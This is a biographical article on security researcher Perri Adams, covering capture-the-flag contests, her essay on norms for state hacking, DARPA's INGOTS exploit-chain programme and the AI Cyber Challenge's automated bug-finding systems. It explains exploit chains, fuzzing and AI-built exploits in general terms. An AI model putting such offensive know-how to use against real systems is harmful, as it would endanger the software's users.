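# Perri Adams: from capture-the-flag hacking to DARPA program manager

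## Education, hacking competitions and first security jobs

Perri Adams is an American computer security researcher who came up through hacking competitions and in June 2022 became a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. There she created the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. She had long done this work by hand before asking research teams to automate it. She has also written about how governments should behave when they hack one another.

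A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name but never check the input's length, so a longer name spills into the neighbouring memory. An exploit is input or code that uses a flaw like this, such as an overlong name whose extra characters make the program run the attacker's commands. A patch is a change to the program's code that removes the vulnerability, such as a line that rejects names over the limit. Reverse engineering is working out what a program does from the machine instructions that the computer runs. People who look for flaws often have to do this because they do not have the readable code that the programmers wrote.

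DARPA mostly pays companies and universities to do research. Its program managers serve limited terms, during which they propose research programs, select the teams and oversee their work. Adams's office, the Information Innovation Office (I2O), runs the agency's computing and cybersecurity research.

### How a Capture the Flag contest works

In a Capture the Flag (CTF) competition, teams break into software prepared for the contest to obtain secret strings called flags. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account, describes the two main formats. In a jeopardy contest, the organisers publish standalone tasks in categories such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web security, and teams earn points for each task they solve. In an attack/defence contest, every team receives a machine running the same vulnerable services, which are programs that answer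 requests over a network. The organisers place new flags in every service at fixed intervals called ticks. Teams steal flags by exploiting their opponents' services while patching their own, and they must keep the patched services working.

This invented example shows why speed matters in both attack and defense. Four teams each run a copy of the same service. In each tick, a team earns a point for every flag it steals, and one more if its own copy goes unexploited while any other copy is exploited. During ticks 1 and 2, every team is still reverse engineering the service and nobody scores. In tick 3, team A uses a working exploit to steal three flags, but leaves its own copy unpatched. Team B finds the attack in its recorded network traffic, patches its copy and replays the exploit against everyone else in tick 4. By tick 5, teams C and D have patched their copies too.

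| Tick (illustration; attack + defence points) | Team A | Team B | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 + 0 | 3 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Team A did all the original work but ties with the team that copied it. If A had patched its own copy before tick 4, B would have had two targets in that tick and none in the next, and A would have won by 7 points to 3.

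Copying of this sort is a normal part of the game. The SRLabs player's team replayed a captured exploit in one 2025 challenge because none of them knew enough about audio modulation to write their own quickly. Teams can also copy each other's patches, and some plant backdoors (hidden ways in) in their patches to catch the copiers. For the 2020 finals, the organisers gave each service a second, "stealth" port, as they explain in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2020* (2020). The victim never saw traffic sent through it, but flags stolen that way counted for half. In the illustration, A would have collected 1.5 points for its first three flags instead of 3, and B would have had nothing to replay.

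### RPISEC and the DEF CON finals

Adams holds a bachelor's degree in computer science from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State and is an alumna of its computer security club, RPISEC, according to DARPA's *Ms. Perri Adams*, a 2022 speaker biography that doesn't give her graduation year. RPI (2025) reported that the student-run club came eighth in the world in the qualifying rounds of CSAW, a student CTF with more than 1,000 teams.

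The DEF CON CTF, which began in 1996 and is part of the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, is widely considered the most prestigious capture-the-flag contest. Adams played in its finals in 2018 and 2020, according to *Perri Adams*, an author's note on Lawfare, the national security site that published her 2021 essay. No public source explicitly names her team, but it was probably RPISEC, since the club reached the finals in both years and the same note calls her a proud member.

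Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) ranks RPISEC tenth of 24 teams, with 397 points to the winner's 940. RPISEC finished one point behind the team above it and one ahead of the team below. The club did better in defence, where it scored 290 points, than in attack, where it scored 102. The best score in each was 400. It earned another 6 points in King of the Hill, in which teams compete for the best solution to a shared problem.

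The 2020 finals were held online because of the pandemic, in four eight-hour shifts. RPISEC came fifteenth of 16 teams, with 211 points to the winner's 970. Even if Adams did play for the club, neither placing is much of a measure of her personally, because the published scores are for whole teams, and finals teams can have thirty or more members.

At DEF CON in August 2025, Adams sat on a panel of vulnerability researchers who told newcomers that CTFs are among the most effective ways into the field, according to Arizona State University's *Teaching the world to hack (for good)*.

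### Organising the contest

By autumn 2022 Adams had moved from playing to organising. DARPA's biography from that time lists her as a current organiser of the DEF CON CTF, and the speaker's note for her conference keynote, Adams's *AI Cats and Mice* (2025), states that she served on the organising committee for two years. Neither source gives the exact years or describes what she did. The Nautilus Institute ran the contest at the time, having taken over from the Order of the Overflow in 2022, as DEF CON (2022) announced.

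More than 1,200 teams entered the qualifying round in May 2022, and a little over 200 of them solved two or more challenges, according to the Nautilus Institute. Sixteen teams advanced: the previous year's winner and the fifteen best qualifiers. One qualifying challenge scattered the pieces of a flag across 24,315 separate programs, too many to read by hand, built for 16 different types of processor. Another involved a small program for TrustZone, a protected area inside ARM processors. A third, the "Missouri Encryption Standard", was a joke challenge that used base64, a common method of writing data as ordinary characters without keeping it secret.

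For the finals the group released six challenges, including Web4Factory, router-pi and corewar-nii, and the Nautilus Institute later published their source code. *Building DEF CON CTF* (2017), by the earlier organisers LegitBS, explains why writing for a final differs from writing for a qualifier. A finals service has to pass regular tests that it still works, and ideally it contains several unrelated vulnerabilities, so that it is hard both to attack and to defend. If it had only one flaw, a good patch would largely end the contest over it.

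The organisers also build more than the challenges. The code releases leave out the systems that deployed the challenges and, according to the notes to the Nautilus Institute's *quals 2022*, the program that validated teams' tickets in the qualifier. On the Thursday before each final, LegitBS ran a full test of the room to check the wires to the tables, the firewall rules and whether the floor had enough electric power.

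Mistakes in any of this can change who wins. The Order of the Overflow, which organised the 2020 contest, wrote in its *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* that virtually all its errors affect the outcome. Players who rated the 2022 finals on the competition site CTFtime (2022) mostly liked the challenges but complained about the infrastructure and the organisers' communication. One took off 40 points for the infrastructure and another 30 for the sudden-death rule in LiveCTF, a new series of streamed one-on-one matches.

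### Boeing, Two Six Technologies and advising DARPA

Adams's paid work in these years is much harder to trace than her competitions. She supported US government customers at Boeing and at Two Six Technologies, a national security contractor. According to DARPA's 2022 biography, those customers included DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense. She then became a technical adviser to DARPA research and development programmes, a job that included building relationships between agencies so that new technology would pass from research into use.

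Public sources give no more detail than this. DARPA's later staff biography, *Perri Adams*, repeats the sequence without adding dates, job titles or project names for either company. The 2021 Lawfare note describes her as a researcher who "works with U.S. Government entities to provide subject matter expertise" but names no employer, so it does not show when the advisory post began. It lists her technical interests as reverse engineering, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and program analysis (using software to examine other software), which are all skills that CTF finals test. She also listed US cyber policy, an interest with a fuller public record.

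### "Responsible Cyber Offense"

States will go on breaking into each other's networks whatever anyone does about defence, so they should agree on how to do it with less damage. Adams, Aitel and colleagues made that case in *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), an essay that appeared in August of that year. Adams wrote it with the security researcher Dave Aitel, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and JD Work, a former intelligence professional at the Marine Corps University. (DARPA's biographies also credit her with writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, but without a title or date that would identify the piece.)

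The essay compares two espionage campaigns. In the first, Russian state hackers hid a backdoor in a product of the software company SolarWinds, which gave them access to thousands of organisations, including the State and Treasury Departments. They disabled almost all of these backdoors without using them and targeted a small number of networks. In the second, hackers whom the White House identified as Chinese government operatives used a vulnerability in Microsoft's Exchange mail software to install backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find. They protected the backdoors with easily guessed passwords, which left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs. Congress and the press focused mostly on SolarWinds. Adams and colleagues considered the Exchange operation much worse and called the Russian one "somewhat responsible hacking".

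Alperovitch and Ward had already compared the two in March 2021 in *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*, likening SolarWinds to keyhole surgery and Exchange to an amputation. The August essay adds an explanation of why carelessness is dangerous between states. Espionage copies data, while an attack corrupts or destroys it, but the two use much the same techniques and tools until the last steps. A spy who accidentally crashes a hospital's network may therefore look like an attacker, and the victim may retaliate. On this view, an operation is irresponsible when it causes harm that its purpose did not require or leaves its purpose open to misreading.

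From this the four derive six technical norms. Operators should test their exploits and implants (programs left on a machine) on replicas of real networks before using them. They should choose each target individually. Hospitals and other off-limits places should stay protected at every stage, so that nobody uses a medical device to reach another network. Software that spreads by itself needs a kill switch and checks that stop it from running on the wrong machines. Operators must close backdoors to criminals and other third parties. Finally, the organisation running the operation needs political authorisation, quality control, and logs of what operators did so that others can review it afterwards.

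Adams and three colleagues wanted Washington to seek reciprocal agreements with Moscow and Beijing against specific reckless hacking techniques. They thought a blanket ban, such as one on all hacking through software suppliers, was too vague to enforce, and that rivals would have no reason to accept it while they doubted that the United States would hold back too. Norms against using weak passwords or hitting targets at random have some chance of holding, because investigators can often detect these practices from the traces an operator leaves. Existing law offered little help. *SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, points out that the US government had not argued that either hack broke international law. Adams and her colleagues conceded that their norms would not stop blatantly dangerous behaviour in the near term, and that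 states which shelter criminals might see no benefit in them.

DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, published a reply that goes through the norms one by one and rejects the idea behind them. It argues that a test range cannot show how an adversary will react. It also points to Stuxnet, the sabotage program attributed to the United States and Israel, which was built for one target but infected more than 100,000 computers. Others may also find a backdoor that its makers think is well hidden, as when hackers linked to China found and used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had allegedly placed in Juniper Networks' equipment. DGAP objects to the word "responsible" as well. A state that hits few targets may only be trying to avoid detection, so restraint proves nothing about its intentions, and calling such an operation responsible lends it approval. DGAP wants states to put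 defence first, through stronger encryption, wider use of multi-factor login and faster patching.

The point about motives weakens the essay's main example, since the Russians had strong reasons of their own to keep SolarWinds quiet. It does less damage to the norms, because a closed backdoor protects its victim from ransomware whether the spy closed it on principle or to avoid detection. The Juniper case is harder to answer, because the essay's norms allow deliberately planted flaws if they are well hidden, and this leaves the judgement to the people with the most reason to be confident. DGAP admits that offence may sometimes be necessary and that a future built on defence is unlikely. The four do not appear to have published an answer.

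Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a later think-tank study based on 34 interviews with researchers and practitioners, lists seven signs that an operation has gone too far. One is the loss of operational control, as with the backdoors left open in the Exchange campaign. Adams and colleagues had hoped that rival powers could agree on limits beforehand. The study differs mainly in its remedy, recommending that the affected state respond firmly, with measures ranging from public attribution to sanctions.

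## Joining DARPA's Information Innovation Office and starting INGOTS

Adams joined I2O as a program manager in June 2022. That autumn DARPA listed her research interests as finding and fixing vulnerabilities, secure software development, reverse engineering, program analysis, and automation in cyberspace operations. Neither automation nor fixing vulnerabilities had appeared in her 2021 Lawfare note.

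She also spoke at two sessions of DARPA Forward, a series of events that the agency held at universities. The first, on 26 October 2022, was about alliances between criminals and state hackers. Her 2021 essay had touched on a related subject, states that shelter criminals. The second session, on 16 November, was titled "Cyber Operations: The Stakes are Only Getting Higher". Public sources do not record what she said at either session.

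In June 2023 DARPA announced Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security (INGOTS), a research program on vulnerabilities that become dangerous when combined. Adams was its program manager.

### Why scoring one flaw at a time is not enough

Software developers often know of more possible flaws than they have time to fix. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Program Aims to Expose and Correct Unidentified Security Flaws*, Adams explained that the products state hackers target contain millions of lines of code, and that testing was finding an exponentially growing number of potential vulnerabilities in them. She said that developers often fail to patch dangerous flaws when they do not fully understand the cause and severity.

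Developers therefore need a way to decide what to fix first. The most common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10 and applies mainly to individual flaws. When it launched INGOTS, DARPA (2023) argued that existing metrics miss many of the factors that separate a harmless flaw from a potent one. An expert can instead test a flaw by trying to write an exploit for it, but this takes time and money, and in a complex system the result may still be incomplete.

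Phones and web browsers make the problem worse because they have several layers of defence. A browser runs a web page's code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the code away from the rest of the device. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and all other programs. A single flaw rarely takes an attacker from a web page to the kernel, so attackers use an exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each makes the next possible.

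This invented chain uses three flaws that look minor when developers judge them separately:

| Flaw (illustration) | Effect on its own | Effect in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The browser reveals where some of its data sits in memory | The attacker learns a location but cannot change anything there | The attacker knows where to aim the second flaw |
| The browser sometimes writes a few bytes in the wrong place | The page crashes, because the attacker cannot aim | The attacker's code runs, but only inside the sandbox |
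| A hardware driver fails to check a request from a program on the phone | Nothing, unless the attacker already has code running on the phone | The attacker's code leaves the sandbox and takes over the phone |

Suppose the developers have 200 reported flaws and time to fix 40. If they rank the flaws by individual severity, all three could fall outside the top 40, even though together they let a web page take over the phone. Fixing any one of the three would break this chain. But an attacker who had a second driver flaw could use it for the third step instead, so the value of each patch also depends on which other flaws remain.

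Real flaws are similarly difficult to rate. Project Zero (2026), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, combined two flaws to attack a Pixel 9 phone without any action from its owner. The first flaw let the team run code in the part of the phone that processes media, and the second let them reach the kernel from there. The second flaw was initially rated only Moderate. Android's reward programme for reported flaws later gave a High rating to a Pixel 10 flaw with identical security impact, as Project Zero (2026) noted in a later post.

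### What DARPA asked research teams to build

DARPA said the programme aimed to create a "new metrology" of interdependent exploitability, a way to measure how much one flaw's danger depends on others. The phrase comes from a notice, published by HSToday, for a meeting of potential bidders on 30 June 2023. DARPA closed the meeting to the press and split it into an unclassified session and one at the SECRET level.

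The solicitation divided the work into four technical areas, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers seek to use artificial intelligence (AI) to uncover cyber security*. Vulnerability triage teams would use automation to rank potential flaws. Severity analysis teams would develop theories and tools to find vulnerabilities and generate proof of them automatically. A third group would design a data architecture for both automatic and manual analysis. Integration teams would find uses for the tools and work with the Pentagon to deploy them.

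The targets were mobile operating systems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth software, and the software that connects a phone to the cellular network. DARPA's announcement also mentioned web browsers. These are all widely used commercial products, so flaws in them affect civilians as well as the military.

DARPA wanted teams to combine program analysis with AI. Teams would build datasets of the features of known vulnerabilities and exploits, which both kinds of tool would use to assess new flaws quickly. For example, program analysis might establish that data from a web page can reach a faulty line of code, while a model trained on past exploits might estimate how useful that kind of flaw would be to attackers.

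INGOTS was to last three years. Teams would design and demonstrate their tools in the first phase, then refine them and extend them to more classes of vulnerability in the second. DARPA planned hackathons and demonstrations during the program, and an evaluation with government partners at the end of each phase. The program would succeed if its tools could measure severity at scale with less expert labour, but neither DARPA's announcement nor the trade press gave a numerical target.

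### Keeping people in the pipeline

In the INGOTS launch announcement, Adams called for "a computer-human pipeline that seamlessly allows human intervention" rather than a fully automatic system. The solicitation described a production line of separate, semi-automatic tools with people working alongside them, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Soliciting Cybersecurity White Papers for INGOTS Program*. Flaws would go through triage, then characterisation, data modelling and testing.

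In her published remarks, Adams explained the purpose of this design better than why full automation would have been worse. She said that the risk in a chain comes from the "emergent behavior" of flaws in combination, so assessing it requires understanding how neighbouring flaws relate. She also wanted to give developers tools that needed less expertise and kept them from spending time on flaws no hacker could use.

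Another likely reason is that mistakes early in a production line carry through to the end. If a triage tool discarded the memory leak in the illustration above as harmless, no later tool could connect it to the other two flaws. A person stepping in after triage might put it back. But people are slow, and the programme existed because there were too many flaws for them to examine. DARPA therefore planned to reduce their role over time, and used the phrase "near-full automation" in its announcement. It went further with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which Adams launched that August, and asked for systems that worked without human involvement.

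### Language models in September 2023

On 14 September 2023 Adams discussed both programmes in a webinar that MeriTalk reported on. She said that large language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text and code, had sometimes found vulnerabilities, but that "they do have limitations" and significant progress was still needed. She expected DARPA to need both traditional computer science and AI, and saw combining them as the main challenge.

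That view was about the models of 2023. Shehada and Qian (2026) found in *Aftershock* that by November 2026 publicly available models had produced 17 working Android exploits from published fixes to Linux, the kernel Android is based on. The exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the AI agent's time and $321 each.

MeriTalk named INGOTS and AIxCC as the programmes Adams managed. Her biographies mention other DARPA programmes, but no public source names them.

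### The redesign of 2024

Adams had expected the first phase to begin in early 2024, but it did not. That July, DARPA added a note to its original announcement, saying it had decided during scientific review of the programme that INGOTS needed a different technical and organisational structure. It gave no further reason, and public sources do not show what part Adams played in the decision. A notice for the new solicitation followed on 13 August, as recorded in SAM Daily's *Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security (INGOTS)* (2024).

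In 2023 the programme treated exploit chains as the threat, and teams were to measure flaws so that developers could fix the ones attackers might combine. The revised programme used chains as the means of testing. A working chain proves that an attacker can gain some degree of control over a system, whereas a severity score only estimates the danger of one component. DARPA's *INGOTS*, the current programme page, describes chains with as few as two components and some with more than a dozen. Some components are exploit primitives, limited abilities such as reading one place in memory, which may be useless on their own.

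Chains were too laborious to build for routine testing. DARPA wanted tools that would create them and maintain them quickly enough to keep up with changes in the systems under test. The description in HigherGov's *HR001125C0015*, a record of one INGOTS contract, shows how the agency reorganised the work:

| | 2023 design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find and rank flaws that attackers could combine | Build, modify and analyse exploit chains |
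| Technical areas | Triage; severity analysis; data modelling; integration | Building chains; analysis and forecasting; testing and evaluation |
| Length | Three years, in two phases | Three years, in three phases |
| Role of people | Able to intervene throughout the pipeline | Build chains by hand in the first phase, with full automation the emphasis of the third |

The second phase would cover "mutability", or how chains can change, and methods for analysing them at scale. Mutability matters because a software update can remove one link and leave the others usable.

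This differed greatly from what Adams had announced. The original design included human intervention, but the new one began with manual work and had automation as its goal. The redesign also made the programme's offensive potential more obvious, since a tool that builds chains to test phones could also build them to break into phones. Shehada and Qian describe their own exploit-building system as dual purpose for the same reason, but DARPA presents INGOTS only as vulnerability research.

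### Contracts and results

DARPA awarded four contracts on 31 January 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four companies tapped to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and fix* (2025). The largest, worth up to $18.6 million, went to Two Six Labs, part of Adams's former employer Two Six Technologies, after an open competition that drew 33 bids. RTX's BBN Technologies won $10.3 million, Kudu Dynamics $7.1 million and Narf Industries $6.8 million. Leidos joined in February with an $8.8 million contract, according to the same publication's *Leidos joins DARPA INGOTS project to use artificial intelligence (AI) to fix* (2025). The five contracts were worth up to $51.6 million in total.

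BBN's job was to build STALAGMITE, the platform on which the programme would test its tools. RTX described it in an August 2025 statement, carried by ASDNews as *RTX to Optimize Cyber Vulnerability Detection for DARPA*. The platform would combine virtual and physical devices so that researchers could repeat automated tests under realistic conditions. Assured Information Security was working with BBN on it. By then the programme's focus had narrowed to Android, though RTX expected the methods to apply elsewhere.

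The Two Six contract ended early. According to HigherGov, its potential end date was moved from 30 January 2028 to 31 January 2026, which left just enough time for the first 12-month phase. DARPA had committed about $4.8 million of the possible $18.6 million. The contract record gives no reason for the change, and public sources don't show whether DARPA dropped one contractor or stopped the whole programme after its first phase.

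It is also unclear who took over from Adams, because DARPA does not name a program manager on its INGOTS page. DARPA's current list of offices includes an Information Processing Techniques Office but no longer includes I2O. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from INGOTS.

Companies outside the programme have since made chain-building much faster. In August 2026 the security company XBOW built a three-flaw chain against Google's Chrome browser in six days. According to Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026), a team of four would have needed roughly six to nine months before language models. XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model, and Google has fixed all three flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). XBOW's researchers split the work into parallel efforts with narrower goals instead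 of asking one AI agent to produce the whole chain, an arrangement closer to Adams's 2023 pipeline than to a single automatic system.

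## Creating the AI Cyber Challenge

Adams's other public programme, AIxCC, was about repairing flaws, whereas INGOTS was about ranking them. DARPA launched AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, as a two-year contest with prizes instead of research contracts.

Adams told the backstory of AIxCC in October 2023 in *The AI Cyber Challenge*, an episode of DARPA's podcast. She discussed it again in May 2026 in the Security Conversations episode *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era*, whose topics included pitching AIxCC inside DARPA and designing a multi-million-dollar challenge "that's allowed to fail".

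The contest could have failed. A month after the launch, Adams was still telling audiences that language models had limitations, and many entrants expected to rely mainly on older methods of program analysis. Andrew Carney, who later took over the contest, explained in OpenSSF's *From Skepticism to Success* (2026) that DARPA sees a question worth answering when a project seems impossible one day and easy the next, and informed experts doubt it. By that reasoning, the contest would have been useful even if no system could repair real software, because DARPA would have learned that the technology was not ready.

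DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. In it, automatic systems worked on compiled programs for DECREE, a simplified operating system built for the event. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC's design and results, calls AIxCC the spiritual successor to that contest. AIxCC gave teams the source code of real open-source projects and asked them to find and fix flaws instead of exploiting them. It also gave them language models, which did not exist in useful form in 2016. Real projects are much messier than purpose-built ones. Wireshark, a network analysis tool used in the final, has 4.9 million lines of code.

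### The launch

The contest opened with $18.5 million in prizes, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023). Up to seven small businesses could receive $1 million each to take part, as ETCentric's *White House Launches $20 Million AI Cybersecurity Challenge* (2023) reported, while anyone else could enter an Open Track without DARPA funding.

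Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to make their technology and expertise available to competing teams. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, became challenge adviser, to steer teams towards problems that mattered to open-source developers. DARPA (2023) said the challenge concentrated on open-source software because volunteers often write it, yet it forms part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those in cars and power grids. "By automatically defending critical software at scale, we can have the greatest impact," Adams said in the announcement.

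DARPA first planned to hold a qualifying event, invite up to 20 teams to a semifinal and send five to the final. In December 2023 it merged the first two stages to give teams more time, and it eventually chose seven finalists. The health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and enlarged the prize pool. The total reached $29.5 million, including $7 million for the small businesses, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*.

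Finalists also had to release their systems as open-source software before they could collect their prizes. Without that condition, the winners could have kept publicly funded tools to themselves.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) finds vulnerabilities and writes patches with no person involved while it runs. The finalists' systems differed a good deal, but most went through these steps:

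1. The system receives the code. In a full scan it searches an entire project, as a developer might before a new release. In a delta scan it concentrates on one recent change.
2. It searches for flaws, usually by fuzzing, which means running the program on masses of generated inputs. A fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to get further. It could find an unchecked 64-character name field just by trying longer names. It does badly when random changes make the input invalid, for example when the text must first survive several rounds of encoding. A language model can read the code, work out what format it expects and write a short script that produces suitable inputs.
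3. It proves the flaw with an input that crashes the program or sets off an error detector. Competitors called this a proof of vulnerability. A scanner's warning that line 50 looks suspicious would not count.
4. It writes a patch. A language model takes the crash report, searches for the cause, which may be far from the line that crashed, and drafts a change.
5. It tests the patch by rebuilding the program, running the triggering input again and usually running the project's own tests. If any of this fails, the system returns to the fourth step with the error messages.

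Teams disagreed about how much to trust the models. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its proofs through direct AI reasoning and used fuzzing as a fallback, according to *AIxCC finals*, a comparison that the finalist Trail of Bits published before the results. Trail of Bits mostly used models to give its fuzzers better starting inputs. Team Atlanta combined many methods, including eight patching agents, because it considered any technique that contributed something unique worth including.

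### Scoring one finding

Points in the final reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save. A patch earned up to 6 points and a proof up to 2. Teams could also judge whether alerts from a scanner were genuine, and could bundle a proof, patch and alert for the same flaw. A submission sent at once earned full points, and one sent at the last minute earned half. Bundles were exempt from this penalty.

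Suppose a system has 12 hours for a task, and points fall evenly over that time. It proves a flaw exists after three hours, patches it after six and correctly links the two in a bundle. This example assumes the bundle earns 3 points, slightly below the average in the final.

| Submission | Possible points | This finding (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | 1.75 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | 4.5 |
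| Verdict on a scanner's alert | 0.5 to 1 | None submitted |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | 3 |
| Total | | 9.25 |

An accuracy multiplier then reduced the total for each task. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy the system would lose almost nothing. At 50% it would lose about 6%, leaving 8.7 points, and at 40% about 13%, leaving 8. Teams could therefore make some wrong guesses without losing much, but not too many. Linking a patch to the wrong flaw lowered the score more. If the system had done this and lost 3 points instead of gaining them, the total would have been 3.25.

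### From Adams to Carney

Adams created the contest but did not run it to the end. DARPA (2023) still named her as program manager on 14 December 2023, when registration opened. Carney had replaced her by the semifinal in August 2024, and Conference Intel's *AIxCC Closing Ceremonies* lists Adams as the challenge's creator and a special assistant to DARPA's director.

Carney had a similar background. He had played in and organised CTF contests and advised DARPA on reverse engineering and automated program repair, according to DARPA's *Andrew Carney*. He was still program manager at the final. The idea, the partnerships and the launch all came during Adams's time. The final's rules took shape under Carney, after the semifinal exposed problems with the earlier rules.

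One of those problems was that a system could not score for a patch unless it had found a triggering input itself, which penalised systems that were better at fixing bugs than finding them. In the final, organisers tested patches against the triggering inputs from every team.

### The semifinal and the final

About 40 systems competed in the semifinal at DEF CON in August 2024. They worked on versions of five projects in which the organisers had planted flaws: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite, the automation tool Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found flaws in every project and patched some in four. One system also found a bug in SQLite that the organisers had not planted. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

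In the much larger final a year later, each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million for first place. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million for second. Theori, which has staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million for third.

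The totals below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and its account of the semifinal:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18, with patches for 11 |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the semifinal systems had only a few hundred dollars of computing each and the models improved considerably between the two rounds. The count of real flaws rose after the announcement. Zhang and colleagues list 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched.

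DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. The cost figure depends on what counts as a task. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 in the final and had 43 proofs accepted, or about $2,400 per proof, although the same money also paid for its 31 successful patches. That is far more than $152, but still much less than weeks of an expert's time would cost.

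### Why some systems did better

The teams' scores differed mostly because some systems kept running and others didn't. Zhang and colleagues had access to the code, the competition database and all seven teams. Team Atlanta was active throughout and scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits and Theori made no further progress from around the time Wireshark appeared. Building it produced about a terabyte of files, which probably filled their disks. Lacrosse finished with 9.6 points because its central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

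Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of its low accuracy. It had been willing to submit up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof, and only 32% of its patches were correct. Theori was ahead before the accuracy multiplier was applied but finished 8.7 points behind, which meant $1.5 million less in prize money.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler tools on the same planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63. When given an input that triggered the flaw, a basic patching agent correctly fixed 31, and Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code fixed 33. They concluded that a system that reliably applied such methods would have finished in the top three.

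The language models probably still helped. Ordinary fuzzing triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have stricter formats. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, probably mainly because of the models. Nobody has rerun the systems with individual parts switched off, so each technique's contribution remains uncertain.

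Many of the study's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and others came from two rival teams and from Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise it. The finding that reliability mattered most favours Team Atlanta, but the study also reports the team's failures, including a silent breakdown on every task from one Java project.

### What the contest left unsolved

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug. Of the two simpler tools' patches that had passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's. One patch to an image library left the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds but left its cause in place. The two top-ranked finalists did better, but 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong.

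Every system and both simpler tools missed seven Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, which leave little evidence of where the fault lies because the program never crashes. The systems could not trigger some flaws in C programs because doing so required completing several encryption steps without a mistake. They also depended on people for the harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs into a project. Five projects in the final had no harnesses, and the organisers left those projects out of the scoring.

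Carney responded to the uneven results in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), saying that the scoreboard accurately measured performance in the contest but not what the systems could do. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, described there how easily his team might have failed too. Six hours before the submission deadline, the team found a serious fault in a single line of its own system, and members got up at 5 a.m. to deal with it. Three unscored practice rounds had not caught every fault of this kind.

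There has been more progress on cost and compatibility than on judging patches. The finalists built their systems for large cloud clusters, which few volunteer developers can afford. Trail of Bits has released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. Researchers at Georgia Tech started OSS-CRS, a project to give the systems a common interface so that developers can combine them.

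### Adoption since the final

Finalists released four of the seven systems on the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three by late September 2025. When they announced the winners, DARPA and ARPA-H also offered finalists another $1.4 million for using their systems on important software, up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the data-storage tool Redis, by the time the scheme ended in March 2026. They had earned $830,000 of the money.

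Hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part, though they were the users DARPA had most wanted to help. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Tyler Nighswander, a Theori researcher who had been on the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators thought their own staff were sufficient and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. It had to build a new system because device software often comes without readable source code.

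Theori turned its system into a commercial product, Xint. In September 2026 DARPA chose Xint.io to examine messaging applications that the military uses, according to the company press release *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026).

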